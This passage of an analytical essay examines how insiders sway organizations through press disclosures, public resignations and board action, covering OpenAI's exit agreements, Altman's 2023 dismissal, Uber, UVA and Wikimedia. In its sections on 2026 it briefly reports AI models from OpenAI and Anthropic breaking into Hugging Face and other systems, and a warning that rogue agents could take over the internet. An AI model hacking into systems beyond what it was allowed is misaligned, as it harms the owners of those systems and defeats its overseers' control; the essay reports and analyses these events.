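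This is an unusually strong result for public criticism. OpenAI changed its conduct, and if it sued a former employee it had silenced for criticising it, that person could show the court the company's own letter. OpenAI also kept to the release. When twelve former employees, including Kokotajlo, filed a court brief in April 2025 opposing its restructuring plans, the company did not invoke the old agreements against them. But former employees still had a duty to protect confidential information, and the letters did not stop OpenAI from writing different contracts for future staff.

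OpenAI could also easily give up the power to cancel vested equity because, by Altman's account, the company had never used it. Keeping the power would have worried current employees who hoped to leave with their equity intact.

### Susan Fowler and Uber

Susan Fowler, an engineer who had left Uber two months earlier, published a blog post about the company on 19 February 2017. She wrote that her manager had propositioned her over the company's chat system on her first day in his team. Human resources told her that it was his first offence and that he was too good at his job for more than a warning. Fowler later met other women who had reported the same man, some before she did, and had been told the same thing.

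Uber's chief executive, Travis Kalanick, ordered an investigation within a day, and the company hired Eric Holder, a former US attorney general, to lead it. A second law firm examined 215 staff complaints about harassment, discrimination, bullying and other misconduct. On 6 June Uber said it had fired more than 20 people. A week later it published Holder's recommendations, which the board had adopted unanimously. The first was to give some of Kalanick's responsibilities to others, and he announced the same day he was taking leave.

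On 20 June, five large investors, including the venture capital firm Benchmark, sent Kalanick a letter demanding his resignation. He resigned within hours. He and his allies controlled a majority of the shareholder votes, so the investors could not dismiss him and had to convince him that staying would be worse for him and for the value of his shares.

Fowler's post led directly to the investigation and the dismissals, but Kalanick's exit had more causes. In the two weeks after the post appeared, Waymo, Google's sister company for self-driving cars, sued Uber over stolen trade secrets, a video showed Kalanick berating an Uber driver, and The New York Times reported that Uber had used software to evade city officials. By June, the investors had a long list of grievances. Fowler had not asked for Kalanick's resignation or made any other demand.

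Most of these changes lasted. Kalanick stayed on the board until 2019 but never ran Uber again, and a deal in January 2018 ended the extra voting rights that had protected him.

### The Wounded Warrior Project

In late January 2016, CBS News and The New York Times reported that the Wounded Warrior Project, a large American charity for injured veterans, was spending lavishly on itself. Both outlets relied on dozens of current and former employees. One of them, Erick Millette, a wounded veteran who had worked for the charity for two years, spoke on camera. According to CBS, the charity spent $26 million on conferences and meetings in 2014, up from $1.7 million in 2010. One event took its staff to a five-star resort in Colorado.

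The board hired a law firm and forensic accountants to investigate. On 10 March, about six weeks after the reports, it dismissed Steven Nardizzi, the chief executive, and Al Giordano, the chief operating officer. It still disputed some of the coverage and said that 94% of the conference spending had gone on services for veterans and their families, but it conceded that the charity's policies and controls had not kept pace with its growth.

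The directors may have acted against the executives, despite partly defending their figures, because they feared losing donors. The charity had taken in more than $370 million in 2015, mostly from the public, and contributions fell sharply after the reports. Later that year, a new chief executive cut about 15% of the jobs. So the scandal also hurt the veterans whom the former employees wanted to help.

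The Free Software Foundation's directors faced similar anger in 2021 and kept Richard Stallman. Their critics wanted the whole board to go, whereas the Wounded Warrior Project's directors could satisfy most of theirs by dismissing two other people. The Wounded Warrior Project's directors also had financial accounts to check, and a board that commissions an investigation can present the outcome as its own finding without admitting that it yielded to the press.

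The two executives lost their jobs through formal action by the board, but the board acted only after former employees had talked to journalists. The same was true of the dismissals at Uber.

### The founding of Anthropic

Some insiders leave without telling the public why. Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, left at the end of 2020, around the same time as several colleagues, including his sister Daniela. In 2021 they founded Anthropic. OpenAI announced Amodei's departure in a friendly post, and the founders published no list of complaints. Amodei later explained that he thought it unproductive to argue with someone else's vision, and better to leave with people he trusted and pursue his own.

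In Hirschman's terms, this was exit with very little public voice. The founders had made no public demands of OpenAI, and there is little sign that it changed course because they left. The company also lost a group of senior people who might have argued for caution in the next dispute.

The people who left OpenAI to found Anthropic gained control of a laboratory. When the Pentagon demanded unrestricted use of AI models in 2026, Anthropic's managers could refuse two of the uses, while staff at Google and OpenAI could only write letters. But their departure also gave OpenAI another strong competitor. Anthropic has long presented itself as the more safety-minded of the two companies, as MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) recounts. That researcher left because he thought the rivalry between the companies was making both reckless.

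### Jan Leike

Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, led a team researching how people could control AI systems much more capable than humans. When OpenAI created the team in July 2023, it promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. Both men announced their resignations in mid-May 2024. Sutskever was polite about the company, but on 17 May, the day Vox first reported on the exit agreements, Leike wrote on X that his team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

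This was mostly opinion, but reporters could check the claim about computing power. Within days, people who knew the team told Fortune that OpenAI had never come close to providing the promised fifth. Altman replied that Leike was right and that the company had "a lot more to do". OpenAI disbanded the team and moved its members to other groups, and Leike joined Anthropic.

On 28 May OpenAI announced a safety and security committee of its board. Altman's membership made it a weak check on him, but he left it that September and Zico Kolter became its chair. The committee still existed a year after Leike resigned, and creating it was the most tangible decision to follow any of the resignations described here. It is unclear how much Leike had to do with it, because OpenAI had also just begun to train its next major model and was still dealing with the scandal over its exit agreements. Leike had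 asked for OpenAI to spend far more of its effort on safety, not for a committee.

### Zoë Hitzig and Mrinank Sharma

Two more researchers resigned publicly in the same week of February 2026. Their statements had little in common, but Barrett (2026), in *AI safety shake-up*, treated such departures as a pattern among people whose job was to build safeguards.

Mrinank Sharma, who had led a team at Anthropic that studied safeguards against misuse, wrote in a letter posted on X on 9 February that "the world is in peril" from AI, biological weapons and a series of connected crises. He said he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let one's values govern one's actions, at work and elsewhere, but gave no examples. He planned to study poetry. Many people read the letter, but it is unclear what Anthropic could have done in response, because Sharma had not identified anything it should stop doing.

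Zoë Hitzig, an economist at OpenAI, resigned on the day the company began testing advertisements in ChatGPT and explained why in The New York Times. She argued that people had told the chatbot about their illnesses, relationships and religious beliefs because they thought it had no ulterior motive, and that advertising would give OpenAI a reason to exploit what they had said. She accepted that the first advertisements would probably follow the company's published principles, but she expected those principles to erode as revenue grew, as she thought Facebook's had. She proposed alternatives, such as having business customers subsidise free users or giving an independent body binding authority over how the company used conversations.

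OpenAI went ahead with the advertisements. Hitzig had told its managers clearly what to do instead, but they needed the revenue, and hardly any of her readers had the power to make them give it up.

### Jacob Coxon

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and attracted far more attention than any of his predecessors. He was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, working on pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage in building a language model. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote on X. He said they were racing towards self-improving AI systems and "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to MPR News.

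Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, pointed out that Coxon's argument was narrower than the headlines suggested. Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate under so much competitive pressure, but he did not accuse either company of faking it. He also thought that researchers who saw the dangers carried on because they expected a rival to go faster if they stopped, and that private companies should not be making such decisions alone.

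Coxon published no documents and described no hidden incident. The most newsworthy statement came from Evan Hubinger, who was staying at Anthropic, where he leads research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. He wrote that Coxon was correct, put the chance that AI would kill everyone within the next decade at more than 10%, and said that Anthropic did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) argued that lawmakers who had ignored earlier warnings listened to Coxon because Hubinger had confirmed his claims. That seems plausible, since it is much harder to dismiss a former employee as disgruntled when the company's head of the relevant research agrees with him.

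#### Congress

Solender (2026) reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, called for urgent action within three days. Ted Lieu promoted a bill that would require AI developers to build in a "kill switch" that a person could operate. Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar said they would soon introduce legislation to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Ruben Gallego proposed a special committee, which Lieu had also suggested privately to Democratic leaders.

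The Republican leaders, who decided what came to a vote, showed no such urgency. The House was due to sit for only four more days before the November elections, and Speaker Mike Johnson planned to use some of that time for a narrow bill on data centres. Some House Democrats asked him to delay the recess until lawmakers had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026). Bullis (2026) wrote in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* that members had already introduced dozens of bills to regulate the industry or help it grow. At the end of September, Congress was still at an impasse.

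New York City's council moved faster. Its speaker, Julie Menin, asked Coxon to testify on 5 October at a hearing on a package of AI bills, one of which would give whistleblowers a share of the penalties companies paid for violations the whistleblowers had reported. The Straits Times reported in *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to send representatives after Menin's office warned that they could face subpoenas. Unlike a former employee, a council can make a company answer questions, though it has authority only within its city.

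#### The chief executives' call for a slowdown

On Saturday 12 September, four days after Coxon's posts, Dario Amodei published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that AI companies had to improve their models more slowly, and warned that within six to twelve months a swarm of rogue AI agents might be able to take over the internet. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Elon Musk, who had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right" an hour later, and that Altman agreed at 12.30 p.m. and Demis Hassabis at 7 p.m. In an interview released the same day, Altman also said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do.

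Little of this went beyond public statements. The firmest commitment was Amodei's promise that Anthropic would give outside evaluators the same access as its employees, so that they could check its safety procedures and report incidents. Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Neither specified what rate of progress would count as slow.

Coxon was delighted and called Amodei's essay "a substantial step" towards the slowdown he wanted, according to ABC News' *Former Anthropic, OpenAI employee sounds alarm over AI development pace* (2026). He said he had not been hoping for a big response and thought its scale showed that the time was right.

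#### The White House accord

Hallas (2026), in *What you need to know about the AI guardrails debate*, noted in mid-September that President Trump had largely dismissed the warnings as fearmongering. But on 29 September he invited the industry's leaders to the White House, where he signed a one-page agreement with Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, called it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the administration's preferred term for AI. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, gave its title as the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities.

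Press accounts divide up the four commitments in slightly different ways, but they amount to this:

- Each company adopts "robust internal controls" on its models.
- Its own staff monitor what the models can do and how they behave, with enough authority to keep them from hacking into other systems.
- An independent external auditor assesses whether the controls work.
- A committee of the company's board reviews the reports of the internal and external auditors.

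Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution, but it was not legally binding. The companies had joined voluntarily, and the White House announced no way to enforce their commitments. Trump said he would name someone to oversee the agreement and suggested that a committee of about ten people would watch over it (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The accord included a statement that it "may make sense" to turn the commitments into law over time. Amodei and Zuckerberg both called the accord a start.

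The companies were already doing some of what they promised, or had promised it before, so even full compliance might change little. A dispute soon arose over how seriously OpenAI took its commitment to outside auditors. Two days after Brockman signed, the company dismissed three safety researchers, one of whom had been a contact for an independent evaluator investigating the July hack. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information, while the researchers denied going outside their duties. Koch (2026), writing with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, saw the dismissals as proof that a company that polices itself will share only what it wants to. Outsiders cannot tell whose account is right, and the accord did not make anyone responsible for finding out.

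#### What the July incident explains

OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face only two months earlier, and Anthropic had disclosed break-ins by its own models about a week after OpenAI's announcement. These incidents could explain much of what happened in September. House Democrats had sent OpenAI 23 questions in August (Stanciuc, 2026, *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline*), so Congress was looking into the company well before Coxon resigned. OpenAI had also said that month that it would slow the development of its Astra model because of the risk of cyberattacks.

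Amodei had also been moving in this direction for some time. In July he signed the statement "Pacing the Frontier", whose title he echoed in his September essay, which discussed the Hugging Face break-in at length as a warning of worse to come. Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, judged that the essay "isn't necessarily a direct response" to Coxon. A 3,800-word essay on such a sensitive subject may well have been started before 8 September. The companies also had other reasons to look cautious. Data centres were unpopular, the elections were 51 days away, and executives who proposed their own restraints might avoid harsher ones.

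The accord addresses the July incident more directly than it addresses Coxon's complaint. Coxon objected to the speed of the race, which none of the four commitments limits. They cover controls, audits and models that hack into other people's systems, as happened in July. Basu accordingly presented the accord as Washington's response to a run of safety failures.

The clearest signs of Coxon's influence are that members of Congress named him and that four rival chief executives agreed in public within four days of his posts. Hugging Face had already been in the news for seven weeks without any such agreement. Most likely, the incident had made people receptive to a warning, and Coxon supplied one they could repeat. If so, similar posts in early July would probably have gone unnoticed.

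#### Criticisms of his account

One senior Democrat told Solender anonymously, "I think he's wrong", and said people who made such extreme predictions usually damaged their credibility. Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the danger, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*.

There are better objections to Coxon's claims. He wrote that AI developers "earnestly believe" their technology could wipe out humanity before the decade is over, meaning within about four years. Hubinger supported him, but with a personal estimate of the risk over the next ten years rather than four. Several Anthropic researchers agreed publicly that extinction was possible, but the views of a few colleagues don't show what people across the industry believe. Hubinger also said that Anthropic was "trying its best", which is hard to square with Coxon's charge that it was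 behaving irresponsibly.

Coxon had worked at Anthropic for only four months. ABC News called him a safety researcher, but he worked on making models more capable. He was well placed to see how competition affected that work, but perhaps less well placed to judge the company's safety research. Still, he had given up his equity and was leaving the industry, so he had nothing obvious to gain.

Others criticized the companies that agreed with him. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya thought Amodei's plan would concentrate power in Anthropic's hands. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, dared the labs to slow down without waiting for the government. Otherwise, he said, the episode was an attempt to write their own regulations or "an election-season psyop". Whatever his motives, this was a fair test. On 28 September OpenAI halted the release of a new model over safety concerns. But by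 mid-October it had also released GPT-6 Astra, which was harder to monitor than earlier models according to OpenAI's own published assessment, as Koch and his co-authors noted.

### Why disclosures get more specific results

After disclosures of fact, OpenAI released its former employees from a clause, and the Wounded Warrior Project dismissed two executives. The resignations that rested on opinion led to a committee, several statements and an accord with no means of enforcement. Part of the reason is surely that a fact points to something specific that managers can change. But how much an organization has to give up may matter more. It loses little by dropping a power it has never used, and a charity can replace its executives. Coxon, by contrast, wanted the most valuable private companies in the world to slow down together. Hitzig's proposals were as concrete as anything in Vox's documents,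 but they failed because advertising was worth a lot of money to OpenAI.

A disclosure about a problem that is expensive to fix would be a better test. On the day of the White House accord, The New York Times reported, partly from internal emails, that OpenAI's executives had dismissed security warnings months before the Hugging Face break-in and had pressed for faster testing. Correcting that would take more than a letter to former staff. Such emails may be more useful in court, for example in California's lawsuit over the break-in, because a company that ignored written warnings will struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen an accident.

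Insiders cannot always choose between press disclosure and public resignation. Fowler could point to her chat messages, and Vox's sources could point to signed contracts. But no document can prove that a future AI system will escape human control, so a researcher who fears this can only offer an informed opinion, and perhaps resign to show that it is sincere.

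## Action by the board

Directors can act on weaker evidence than a journalist would print or a court would accept. They can dismiss a chief executive simply because they no longer trust him, and they need only a majority vote of the board to do it. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman for this reason in November 2023. Within five days it had agreed to take him back, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him lost their seats.

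### Directors' powers and duties

A board appoints the chief executive and can dismiss them. It approves large transactions, so it can refuse a merger or investment that the managers want. It can also hire lawyers or accountants to investigate the managers. A director who loses a vote can ask for documents and keep arguing, but cannot give anyone orders.

Directors' fiduciary duties limit how they use these powers. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves before they decide, and the duty of loyalty requires them not to put their own interests first. Directors of an ordinary company usually try to make its shares more valuable, while directors of a charity have to put its purpose ahead of the wishes of its staff or business partners. American courts rarely overrule directors who decide in good faith, on reasonable information and without a conflict of interest. This deference protects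 a board whether it dismisses its chief executive or keeps him after hearing the complaints about him.

On paper, few directors were freer to act against a successful chief executive than those on OpenAI's nonprofit board. By 2023 the business they controlled was worth tens of billions of dollars, but OpenAI had warned investors that the mission came before profit. The independent directors did not work at OpenAI and held no equity in it. The board chose its own members, so neither the staff nor Microsoft, the largest investor, could vote anyone off it.

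An employee with a complaint about the chief executive has no right to put it on the board's agenda. The employee can use a hotline, write to the chair or the company's senior lawyer, or speak privately to a director. Independent directors are the obvious people to approach, but they work part-time and get most of their information from the managers they oversee. Toner, who was an independent director of OpenAI, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company that she had learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter. She was not surprised, because she was used to the board not being "very informed about things", as Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026) reported in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*. Musk's lawsuit asked the court to remove Altman, and much of what the public knows about the board's earlier dismissal of him comes from the trial in the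 spring of 2026.

### The complaints about Altman

Three directors left OpenAI's board during 2023, for different reasons. The six who remained were Altman; Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who chaired the board; Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist; and three independent directors. The independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer website Quora; Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur.

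Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. He testified in October 2025 that he had not proposed it because he thought it would fail unless most of the directors were "not obviously friendly with Sam" (*Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*). After the three departures, he and the independent directors held four of the six votes.

Much of his evidence came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. In September 2022 she had written a list of complaints about Altman's management, apparently for him to read, describing "constant panic" and priorities that kept changing. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) quotes her later testimony that Altman would say "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". She said her concerns were entirely about management.

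In the autumn of 2023 Sutskever took his own concerns to the independent directors. One of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots. Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another, and a second memo criticising Brockman. He sent both as disappearing emails because he feared they would leak. He withheld the first memo from Altman because he thought Altman would "find a way" to make the discussions disappear.

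OpenAI's lawyer later got Sutskever to admit that he had done little checking. Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. He had also repeated her claims that Y Combinator, a start-up investment firm, had pushed Altman out as its head, and that the payments company Stripe had essentially fired Brockman. He had not asked Brockman about the Stripe claim, or spoken to the colleague who was Murati's source for the story about Altman. Paul Graham, a founder of Y Combinator, has denied that the firm fired Altman and says it made him choose between two jobs. Sutskever's memo named several people the directors might want to interview, but he did not recall any discussion of interviewing them. He said he had not spoken to them himself because "it didn't occur to me".

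The memo was therefore weaker evidence than its length suggested, but Murati had described many of the events from direct experience and stood by her criticisms under oath. According to Field (2026), in *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*, the independent directors also had their own grievances, including what Altman had told the board about safety procedures and about his ownership of OpenAI's start-up fund. Some directors had also compared accounts and concluded that he had misled one of them into thinking another wanted Toner to leave.

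That quarrel followed an article Toner published in October 2023, which criticised OpenAI and praised Anthropic. Sutskever thought the article was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director, and at one point told Altman that he supported removing her from the board. A few weeks later, he and Toner both voted to remove Altman.

### Five days in November 2023

On Thursday 16 November the four directors signed a document that dismissed Altman and made Murati interim chief executive.

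The directors told Altman of their decision the next day. He testified that they accused him of not being consistently candid and refused to explain why, according to Lopatto and Field (2026). He warned them that announcing the decision in a blog post would cause chaos, and they replied that it was too late to stop it. In the post, OpenAI (2023) repeated the accusation about candour without giving an example, and called the decision the result of "a deliberative review process". The directors also removed Brockman as chairman but expected him to stay on as an executive. He and three other employees, including the director of research, resigned that day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023).

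Over the weekend the directors negotiated with Altman about his possible return while looking for someone else to run the company. Executives told them that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner replying that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission. Her reply is defensible as a statement about a charity's duties, since directors may have to close an organisation that can no longer serve its purpose, but she was speaking to people whose jobs depended on the company.

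The directors also held a call with Dario and Daniela Amodei about merging with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken charge of OpenAI. Sutskever opposed the idea and remembered Toner as the most supportive director. He did not know which side had suggested it. The talks ended almost at once, after Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

Murati had meanwhile begun trying to bring Altman back. On Sunday night the directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video streaming company Twitch. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, then announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI unit at Microsoft, and the company said other OpenAI staff could join them. Altman had asked Murati by text message whether it was time to send the board a letter from the employees. She replied that it "wouldn't matter" because the directors didn't care if everyone quit.

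On Monday 20 November, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and Brockman and then resigned. Field puts the final number of signatories at more than 750. Murati's name came first. Sutskever, who was one of those directors, also signed and said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal.

Late on Tuesday 21 November the two sides agreed that Altman would return. D'Angelo stayed on the board. Bret Taylor, a former chairman of Twitter, joined as chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined as a director. Fortune (2023) described the new board as more favourable to Altman, but he and Brockman did not immediately regain their seats. An outside investigation was to follow. When Altman formally returned on 29 November, he told staff that OpenAI had not lost "a single employee".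 Microsoft received a non-voting observer's seat on the board, which it gave up the following July.

### The outside review

In December 2023 Taylor and Summers hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The firm interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. It found that the old board had acted within its "broad discretion" in dismissing Altman, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". These findings are compatible because a board can be entitled to dismiss a chief executive without being required to.

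WilmerHale attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust. It criticised the directors for acting quickly and without a full inquiry, and for not warning important stakeholders or letting Altman answer the board's concerns. But it found that the directors had described their reasons accurately in the November announcement. According to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024), Taylor told reporters that WilmerHale had concluded the old board acted in good faith.

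On 8 March 2024 OpenAI announced that Altman was rejoining the board and that three new directors were joining it. It also said it was creating an anonymous hotline for staff and contractors and strengthening its conflict-of-interest policy. It published a summary of WilmerHale's findings but not the full report, so outsiders still cannot compare the directors' specific allegations with what the lawyers found. Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director, testified that this bothered her more than anything else about the episode. Zilis has children with Musk, so she was not a neutral witness, but someone with no connection to him could reasonably make the same complaint.

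### Why the dismissal failed

A common explanation is that the directors never gave convincing reasons. Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI researcher, thought they had meant well and made a decision that was wrong but not unreasonable. He argued that even if it had been right, they owed everyone affected a clear explanation. Nadella testified that he could not get specifics from them and called the affair "amateur city", according to Courthouse News. Most observers agree that the silence did great damage, because employees had to decide whether to back a leader they knew without being able to assess the accusation against him.

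An explanation might not have saved the decision. Toner says that a pattern of small deceptions is hard to convey because Altman could explain away any one of them. A stronger reason for doubt is that the two executives who knew the complaints best both signed the letter. One of them, Murati, had supplied the evidence, and the directors had taken her through their reasons again that weekend. But a public statement from her might have had more effect than anything the directors could write. Toner testified that Murati "seemed totally uninterested" in telling her team how much her conversations with the board had contributed to the dismissal.

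Money may have swayed some of the signatories. Investors were about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and without Altman the sale might have collapsed, costing many employees life-changing sums. But a large stake does not prove that someone signed for the money. Sutskever testified that he had not been worried about losing his equity that weekend, and by 2026 he put his stake at about $7 billion, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026). Others may have sincerely believed that they were saving the mission.

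Microsoft's job offer made the threat to leave much more credible. Employees who would otherwise have had to find jobs one by one could move together to a company that already supplied OpenAI's computing power. Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (2024), and had a strong interest in keeping the team intact. Nadella testified that he also wanted to stop Altman and Brockman from starting a rival company or joining Google or Musk. Zilis recalled Nadella saying at the time that Microsoft was "below them, above them, around them". But Microsoft did not cause the revolt, since people had begun resigning on Friday, two days before Nadella made his offer.

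The directors prepared poorly. Sutskever testified that the process was rushed because the board was "inexperienced" in such matters. He had expected the staff not to feel strongly about the decision, and WilmerHale found that the directors had not foreseen that their decision would destabilise the company. They also named Murati as interim chief executive without securing her public support. According to Toner, Murati was willing to serve only if the board could "legitimize" its decision, whereas Toner thought Murati had to help make it legitimate. Toner told the court that Murati was waiting to see which side would prevail and did not realise that her own position would help decide the outcome.

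Toner's account is convenient for her, since it shifts some of the blame to Murati. But if Murati had told the staff on Friday that she had raised many of the complaints herself, the directors would have had at least one ally whom employees trusted. Without one, they relied on legal authority over people who could all leave. The dismissal most likely failed because the staff had a good alternative and the directors gave them no reason to reject it, and the share sale made both problems worse.

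### The case for Altman

Altman's defenders say the directors failed because they were wrong. In their view, he was an effective chief executive with some bad management habits, and the board dismissed him on second-hand evidence without hearing his side. Nearly everyone who worked for him wanted him back. Altman told the court that he was "not trying to deceive the board" and regretted the misunderstandings, according to ABC7 News. He said he had held the start-up fund temporarily for tax reasons and had never received any money from it. While the outcome was still uncertain, he had texted Murati that he was willing to "just walk away" if that would help.

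Taylor and Summers defended Altman in The Economist in May 2024. They wrote that they had found him "highly forthcoming" in six months of almost daily contact, and that the WilmerHale review had rejected the idea that any AI safety concern required replacing him. Commenters on Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI: Helen Toner Speaks* (2024) answered that a chief executive would naturally be careful with new directors just after the old ones had dismissed him. Marcus, in *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection*, objected that the old board had complained about candour, not an immediate danger. He is right about the complaint, but directors who cannot trust what they are told will also struggle to oversee safety.

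Altman's strongest argument is that the directors could have put their allegations to him, or hired a law firm before the vote instead of leaving that to their successors. The directors feared he would use any warning to organise against them, and how quickly he gathered support after the dismissal suggests they were right to worry.

The staff letter is weaker evidence in Altman's favour, because most signatories had never seen the memos and could not know how he behaved with the board. Murati, who did know, wanted him back but testified in 2026 that the problems had continued after his return. A person could believe both that Altman often misled people and that the board made a mistake in removing him when and how it did.

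### Toner and McCauley's conclusion

Toner and McCauley published their assessment in The Economist a few days before Taylor and Summers replied. They stood by Altman's dismissal and argued that companies developing advanced AI could not govern themselves reliably under the pressure to make profits, so governments had to regulate them. They pointed to Altman's return to the board and the departure of senior safety researchers as signs that OpenAI's experiment in self-governance was going badly. According to The Star's *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* (2024), Taylor's board agreed that AI needed effective regulation but disagreed with Toner and McCauley's account of events at the company.

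One failure, partly the directors' own fault, doesn't prove that self-governance is impossible. A more experienced board might have kept Altman out or found a way to supervise him. But OpenAI's directors had advantages that few other labs could offer. Their legal duty was to a public mission, no shareholder could remove them, and the independent directors had no financial stake in the company. Their decision still didn't last a week, so directors who answer to investors will probably find it even harder to slow down a profitable lab. Toner and McCauley's best-supported claim is that outsiders shouldn't rely on a board alone.

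### The University of Virginia, 2012

The revolt at OpenAI had a close precedent at the University of Virginia, a public university where nobody had shares to sell. On 8 June 2012 Helen Dragas, who chaired its board, told the university's president, Teresa Sullivan, that she had the votes to remove her. Dragas had canvassed the other members individually, and the full board had never met to discuss the removal. Sullivan agreed to resign after less than two years in office.

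The university announced this two days later and attributed it to a "philosophical difference of opinion". Dragas later said the university needed to change faster, particularly in areas such as online teaching, but few professors thought this justified removing a president they respected. The faculty's elected senate passed a vote of no confidence in the board. Thousands of people protested on campus, some donors threatened to stop giving, and the board's vice-chairman resigned.

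Virginia's governor, who appoints the board, then told its members to settle the matter by 26 June or he would ask all of them to resign. They met that day and voted unanimously, with Dragas in favor, to reinstate Sullivan. The governor reappointed Dragas within days, and Sullivan remained president until 2018.

Sullivan's supporters got what they asked for without a rival employer offering to hire the whole faculty. The governor's ultimatum pressured the board in another way, because he could replace its members. Nobody had equivalent power over OpenAI's directors in 2023, so they could lawfully have refused to resign and kept control of a company with hardly any staff.

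On both boards, a few members gathered votes in private, gave the person they were removing no proper hearing, and gave the public an explanation too vague to be persuasive. This strengthens the argument that poor preparation contributed to the OpenAI board's failure, because it did the same damage at a university with no investors or pending share sale.

### The Wikimedia Foundation, 2015 and 2016

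In contrast, the board of the Wikimedia Foundation, the American charity that runs Wikipedia, kept the executive director, Lila Tretikov, when many staff wanted her to go. In a survey in late 2015, only about one in ten employees expressed confidence in the senior leaders. Employees also complained of secrecy, particularly about plans for an ambitious search project.

One trustee, James Heilman, talked to employees about their concerns and pressed for more openness about the project. Wikipedia's volunteer editors had helped choose him for the board in an election earlier in 2015. On 28 December the trustees voted eight to two to remove him and said they had lost trust in him. Heilman attributed this partly to his dealings with staff and his push for transparency, but other trustees disputed his account.

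As discontent grew, several experienced employees left and others criticised Tretikov on public mailing lists. In February 2016 the foundation published the agreement for a $250,000 grant towards the search project, and editors found that its scope was wider than they had understood from earlier statements. Tretikov announced her resignation on 25 February and left at the end of March. In 2017 the editors voted Heilman back onto the board.

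The trustees never publicly dismissed Tretikov, so her resignation seems to have resulted mainly from open criticism and a steady loss of staff. Their power to dismiss her may still have mattered. An executive director who resigns under pressure usually has some idea of how the board would vote, and private conversations with the trustees could have led her to resign, but no public vote confirms this.

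### When a board's legal power is real

At OpenAI, Virginia and Wikimedia, the staff or faculty eventually got the leader they wanted, or got rid of the one they didn't. These disputes became famous partly because people resisted, so they make boards look weaker than they are. Boards often replace chief executives, and most employees carry on working.

A board can usually dismiss a chief executive successfully if enough people are willing to work for the replacement. The Wounded Warrior Project's directors had an easier task than OpenAI's because donors and many former employees already wanted the executives gone. If the chief executive is popular, directors need evidence they can show the staff and a successor who will defend the decision in public. They also need to know what the main investor or funder will do, because investors can force out even a chief executive they cannot outvote,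 as Uber's investors did.

Refusing a transaction takes less cooperation than replacing a chief executive. If directors decline to sign a merger agreement, the merger does not happen, and no employee has to carry out the decision. Angry staff can still leave and investors can withhold their next payment, but they would be pushing for a change instead of a return to how things were. An insider who wants to stop a particular deal may therefore have a better chance with the board than one who wants a new chief executive, if the directors learn of the deal before they approve it.

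OpenAI's board could still dismiss Altman in 2026, but Olson (2026), in *OpenAI Has the Person to Curb Its Wild Spending*, saw "little chance of another dramatic termination". Three of the four directors who voted to dismiss him have left. Summers has also left, after lawmakers released his correspondence with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, as Metz (2025) reported in *Larry Summers steps down from OpenAI board over Epstein ties*. The company has raised about $175 billion, by Altman's count, so it depends less on Microsoft but has many more investors to satisfy. Its 2025 agreement with two attorneys general requires more separation between the boards of the foundation and the company. Extra independent directors would help most if they had their own sources of information and a possible successor to Altman whom the staff would follow.

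## Lawsuits by founders, donors and staff

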